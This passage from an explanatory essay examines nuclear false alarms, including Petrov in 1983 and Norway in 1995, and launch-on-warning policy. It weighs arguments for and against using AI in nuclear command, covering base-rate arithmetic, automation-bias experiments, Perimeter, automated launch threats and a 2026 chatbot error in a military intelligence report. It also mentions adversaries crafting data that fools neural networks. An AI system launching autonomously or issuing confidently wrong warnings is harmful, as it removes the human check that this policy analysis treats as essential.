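Garwin allowed for false warnings by proposing to launch only some of the missiles and arm them later. The delay might even restore the missing check, since radar reports could arrive before the American missiles reached their targets. But Borning's third objection still applies, and it seems to be the most serious problem with the plan. Soviet commanders would see 50 missiles approaching and might retaliate at once, because they would have no way to know that the warheads were unarmed.

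### Blair's alternative

Formal policy may matter less than what the forces are prepared to do. Blair told Congress that the United States was already "operationally geared for launch on warning" because it had little confidence that it could absorb an attack and then retaliate. He called the warning system "fairly fault tolerant", but said it was not fault tolerant enough to justify relying on it for launch on warning.

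Blair proposed "no immediate second use" as a long-term goal. Under this policy, the United States would withhold authority for offensive operations for 24 hours after a Soviet attack. This would leave time to recognize a false alert, most obviously because no warheads would arrive.

The weapons could survive the wait because many were on submarines. Borning's main doubt was whether leaders and their communications could survive long enough to give the order. Some experts thought a Soviet strike on communications could prevent any order to retaliate, and an enemy who believed this might be tempted to try. Blair's plan also depends, then, on a command network that nobody can fully test under nuclear attack. But if that network failed, the failure would delay or prevent retaliation rather than start a war by mistake. For someone mainly worried about false alerts, that is a strong argument for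 the delay.

### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

Soviet warning systems produced false alerts too, and the best known occurred on the night of 26 September 1983. Early-warning satellites appeared to detect several missiles launched from the United States. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Checks of the equipment and software had found no fault, but the operators could not see a launch in the satellite images. Petrov also doubted that the United States would attack without warning or with so few missiles, and he knew the system was new and not very reliable. A commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

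Podvig thinks the usual view of the Petrov incident exaggerates the danger. That view, expressed by the William J. Perry Project, is that a launch was likely if Petrov had not reported the alarm as false. The alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, but there is no evidence that anyone there considered acting on it. The most serious step they could have taken was a "preliminary command", which only enables communication channels to carry a launch order. Under Soviet procedures, commanders would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

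Other Soviet incidents resemble the American ones. In January 1978, a radar commander used the combat computer to simulate a Chinese attack as a demonstration for a visiting party official, without telling headquarters. The alarm reached the General Staff, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an alert order to about 30 missile command centres, and only one of them obeyed it.

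The documentary record is very thin, so Podvig relied largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Still, his account supports Borning's case against launch-on-warning better than the usual story does. Petrov's judgement mattered, but the Soviet Union was also protected, in case he was wrong, by procedures that didn't require an immediate decision.

In the second famous case, on 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar detected a large research rocket that Norway had launched northwards to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for communicating with military leaders and authorising a preliminary command. Podvig doubts this, because no knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed it and there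 is some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden gives a more alarming account, writing that American and Russian missile crews have each come close to launching twice since the late 1970s. His claim about the American crews is hard to reconcile with the evidence that officers quickly recognised the alerts as false.

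If Podvig's version of 1995 is right, it also affects the estimate by Barrett and colleagues, who counted 1995 as the only time a leader had considered a launch and decided against it. Without this case, their formula would raise the average chance of a launch in calm times from one third to one half, even though a less dangerous history should be reassuring. This is another reason not to take the exact numbers too seriously.

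### Current American and Russian policy

The United States has kept the option of launching its silo-based missiles before attacking warheads arrive. Officials usually call this "launch under attack", though some authors use that term only for a launch based on two kinds of sensor. The Pentagon adopted the posture as an "interim" measure, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, and it was still in effect in September 2024.

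Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies. A 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as a clear sign that Russia might launch on warning data alone. But he says the wording may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain. He thinks the basic procedures are probably still the Soviet ones.

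Supporters of the American option make a similar argument about uncertainty. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, in War on the Rocks, defends it as a way to deter a first strike and warns that precise conventional weapons may also come to threaten the silos. But Common Dreams (2015) reported that a group of American and Russian generals called launch-on-warning a Cold War relic "whose risk today far exceeds its value". They argued that both countries could give it up without weakening deterrence, because enough of their forces would survive a first strike to guarantee retaliation.

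## How the argument is applied to AI, and the case against it

Borning wrote only briefly about AI, and he mostly had in mind expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules written by specialists. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had proposed the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year, $600 million programme of work on AI and microelectronics. DARPA wanted a robot vehicle for reconnaissance and attack, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system that would monitor incoming information, suggest courses of action and send out orders.

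Borning expected the battle management system to give useful answers only in situations its rule-writers had anticipated. He also called computer systems, including the AI of the time, "notoriously lacking in common sense", because they typically gave no sign that they had reached the limits of their abilities.

He had less evidence for his claim that the Pentagon planned to integrate these weapons with its nuclear forces. He quoted a line from DARPA's plan about vehicles able to operate in "high-radiation environments". That may refer to a nuclear battlefield, but it isn't a plan to put a computer in charge of nuclear weapons.

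Later writers on AI in nuclear command use much of the same reasoning, but there is little sign that they got it from Borning. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses tight coupling and software that fails in unforeseen situations, but it draws on Charles Perrow's work on accidents and Scott Sagan's on nuclear safety. Borning also used the idea of "normal accidents" in complex systems, so the resemblance may come from a shared source. Two experimental studies, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) and *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), do not cite him. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson comes closest to his position, but she bases her argument in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) on almost 40 years of her own work.

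### From written rules to training data

Most current AI learns from examples, so its developers don't have to describe every situation in advance. But the specification problem remains, because the examples have to represent the situations the system will meet. If nobody had thought to include radar echoes from the moon in the examples, a learning system at Thule in 1960 might also have mistaken the rising moon for a missile attack.

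According to Horowitz and colleagues, there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. A learning system could at best flag something as unusual. It would also have difficulty inferring intentions, since a country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to respond to an attack it fears.

This objection is much stronger against predicting an attack than against recognising a missile in flight. Countries test missiles regularly, so there is real satellite and radar data on single launches. But there is no real data on an attack by several hundred missiles at once, only simulations, which leave out whatever their designers failed to consider.

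The Soviet Union once relied on a computer for this kind of prediction. The KGB's program VRYAN compared the strength of the two sides so that it could warn leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. The program's assessments reinforced the leaders' fears, and would have done so even without coding errors, because intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched those fears. This contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of its forces during a NATO exercise.

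Some newer systems attach a confidence score to each answer, which partly addresses Borning's complaint that computers don't show when they face a situation they can't handle. But the score can be wrong. Horowitz and colleagues describe how an adversary can craft data that a neural network will misidentify with high confidence. They concluded in 2019 that machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control.

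Other objections are weaker now than when they were made. In 2024, Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argued in War on the Rocks that AI often lacks the understanding of context that helped Stanislav Petrov recognise the false alarm of 1983. A current language model could probably weigh Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm sensibly, such as the small number of missiles reported. It is harder to know how the model would handle a situation that nobody had thought to test.

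### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a system screens 10,000 events a year, wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, and never misses a real attack. It will produce ten false alarms a year. If a real attack happens once in 1,000 years on average, there will be 10,000 false alarms for every real attack, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 1 in 10,000.

If the error rate were a hundred times lower, about 99 percent of alarms would still be false.

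An alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis. If there is a 1 percent chance of attack during a 30-day crisis, and the system averages about 0.8 false alarms in that time, an alarm has roughly a 1 in 80 chance of being real. Officers would be right to take it more seriously, although it would still almost certainly be false.

These numbers are illustrative, but the conclusion holds whenever attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Accuracy figures are also easy to misread. The system in this example handles 99.9 percent of harmless events correctly, but this does not mean that each alarm has a 99.9 percent chance of being real.

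### The case for AI in nuclear command

The strongest argument for AI uses the same arithmetic. If false alarms are the main danger, removing nine in ten of them would be a large improvement, even if most of the remaining alarms were still false. Horowitz and colleagues think AI could help officers pick out threats and false cues from large amounts of data, and could give leaders more time to decide. They point out that automation has already made airliners and nuclear power plants safer.

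The false alerts of 1980 support this view. Software could have compared SAC's display with the direct sensor data almost instantly, without advanced AI.

AI could greatly reduce the share of alarms still unresolved when a decision is due. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, halving the average time that officers need to resolve an alarm would cut that share from about 40 percent to about 16 percent when missiles from a nearby submarine set the deadline.

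Automation might also make it easier for leaders to wait. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for use in a crisis. Accounts of it differ, but the basic design was as follows:

1. Sensors looked for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected an explosion, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
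3. If no order to halt came within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch passed to duty officers in a bunker.

Former Soviet officers said Perimeter was meant to relieve pressure on their own leaders, who would not have to "use or lose" their weapons on an ambiguous warning. This is a serious argument, because Perimeter would wait for explosions, unlike launch-on-warning, and left the last decision to a person. But its sensors and communications would have had to work in conditions that nobody could test. Borning had a similar objection when the director of the Strategic Defense Initiative proposed putting important parts of that system under automatic control only during a crisis. He thought a crisis was the worst possible time for an accidental activation.

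The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States may need an AI-based system of this kind because new weapons leave little time to respond. But Schwartz and Horowitz say that nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about AI, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

For now, the Pentagon seems to be giving priority to other uses of AI. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some work on nuclear uses continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

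### Whether people would catch the errors

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person notices when the machine is wrong, and automation bias makes this less likely. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. People had the final say on firing, but Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

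People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Kahn and colleagues studied both problems in an experiment that compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They could change their answer after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was sometimes wrong.

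When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the public. The study's simpler figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower because they also include trials in which the advice was correct. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

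The cadets' result is encouraging, but an exercise done for a little course credit is very different from a nuclear alert. The experiment also didn't test whether people overlook a danger when the machine gives no warning.

Another result is more worrying for nuclear warning. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been tested extensively. This is sensible if the tests resemble the real task, but peacetime tests of a warning system do not resemble a crisis.

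Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate. Some of the benefit of better AI could therefore be lost. If it cut false alarms from ten a year to one, but officers became ten times as likely to believe each one, they would believe as many as before. Nobody knows how large this effect would be in a missile warning centre.

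Horowitz and colleagues suggest a modest remedy of showing operators what the sensors actually measured. Petrov's screen displayed "launch" and "missile strike" when the satellite had detected only a flash.

### Leveson's case for keeping AI out

Leveson would keep AI out of nuclear command, and use as little ordinary software as possible where hardware is easier to verify. She thinks very conservative engineering is the main reason the false alerts of the past 50 years caused no disaster. In her view, nobody can show that AI is trustworthy enough, now or in the foreseeable future.

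Part of her argument is that accidents can happen even if every component works. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during descent, they produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. Following its requirements, the software treated these signals as a sign of landing and shut down the engines too early. Testing an AI system by itself would not rule out this kind of accident once the system was connected to sensors, communications and people.

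Leveson is more optimistic than Borning about conventional software. She cites the space shuttle's flight software as proof that careful work can produce very few errors, whereas Borning used the shuttle's delayed first launch as an example of failure. Both are right, since a serious fault reached the launch pad even in this unusually careful project.

Leveson's rule would also exclude AI that might catch false alerts, which is its main drawback. How much this matters depends on what the AI is allowed to do. Mistakes by an AI that can raise the alarm or recommend a launch could help start a war, while mistakes by one that can only cast doubt on a warning might delay retaliation. The more limited AI seems much easier to justify for a country whose submarines would survive an attack.

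Chinese officials might set similar software to raise an alarm on weaker evidence. According to Horowitz and colleagues, they worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, because they fear a surprise strike could disarm them.

### Automated threats

A government might also automate a launch to make its threats more believable. A leader may hesitate to start a nuclear war that would destroy their own country, and an automated launch would not depend on that leader's decision. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with surveys in Britain.

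Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat |
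|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | About 39 percent in both versions | 9 percentage points lower with automation |

The second survey used milder wording and no longer told participants that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz later wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for a general audience, that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down. That is a little too simple, since the politicians did not find the automated threat more credible.

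Participants also learned that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, this would be difficult to prove. Horowitz and colleagues compare this difficulty to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other driver to see.

Borning assumed that governments would want reliable systems, but the surveys point to a motive his argument does not address. In the two surveys of the public, people thought an accidental launch was more likely with automation. That fear could make the threat more effective, so a government using automation for blackmail might see less reason to reassure others that its system is safe.

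### Two events of 2026

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, was seeking AI to combine information about space and missile threats. DIU's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, covers radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports. New data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. These limits apply to the software, not to how quickly anyone would have to make a decision.

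*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the project as a missile defence tool. DIU's request closely matches the data fusion that worried Borning, though it does not mention nuclear command. He feared that people would have less time to check a computer's output as the amount of data grew. DIU wants alerts that can support "automated workflows" as well as human analysts.

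It also calls for confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from. The record is especially important because, if one AI system merges satellite and radar data with intelligence reports, a single error could make all three appear to agree, which would defeat the purpose of dual phenomenology. Officers would need access to the separate sources to notice the error.

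The second event was an intelligence failure outside nuclear command. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship before the report turned out to be false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on unnamed sources. *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), Raw Story's retelling of the CNN story, says that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. Raw Story's headline goes too far, since nobody can know how China would have responded.

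The case still matters for nuclear warning because intelligence can affect how officers interpret an alarm. It also shows how AI errors can differ from older computer faults. The chip that failed in June 1980 produced nonsensical numbers, which helped officers reject them. A chatbot's mistake can look like a competent report, so it may be more like the simulated attack of November 1979.

### Commitments on human control

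In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, a commitment the United States had already made on its own. Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step but think much work remains.

International efforts on military AI also address automation bias. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration stating that governments should train the people who use military AI to understand its limits. At the United Nations, a provisional May 2025 text on autonomous weapons calls for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias. Neither document deals specifically with nuclear command.

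A promise that a human will decide does not by itself limit the use of AI in producing the warnings that person receives. In June 1980 people were in control, but they also had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty machine. A president who saw only an AI system's combined picture would still make the final decision, but would have no independent way to check that picture.
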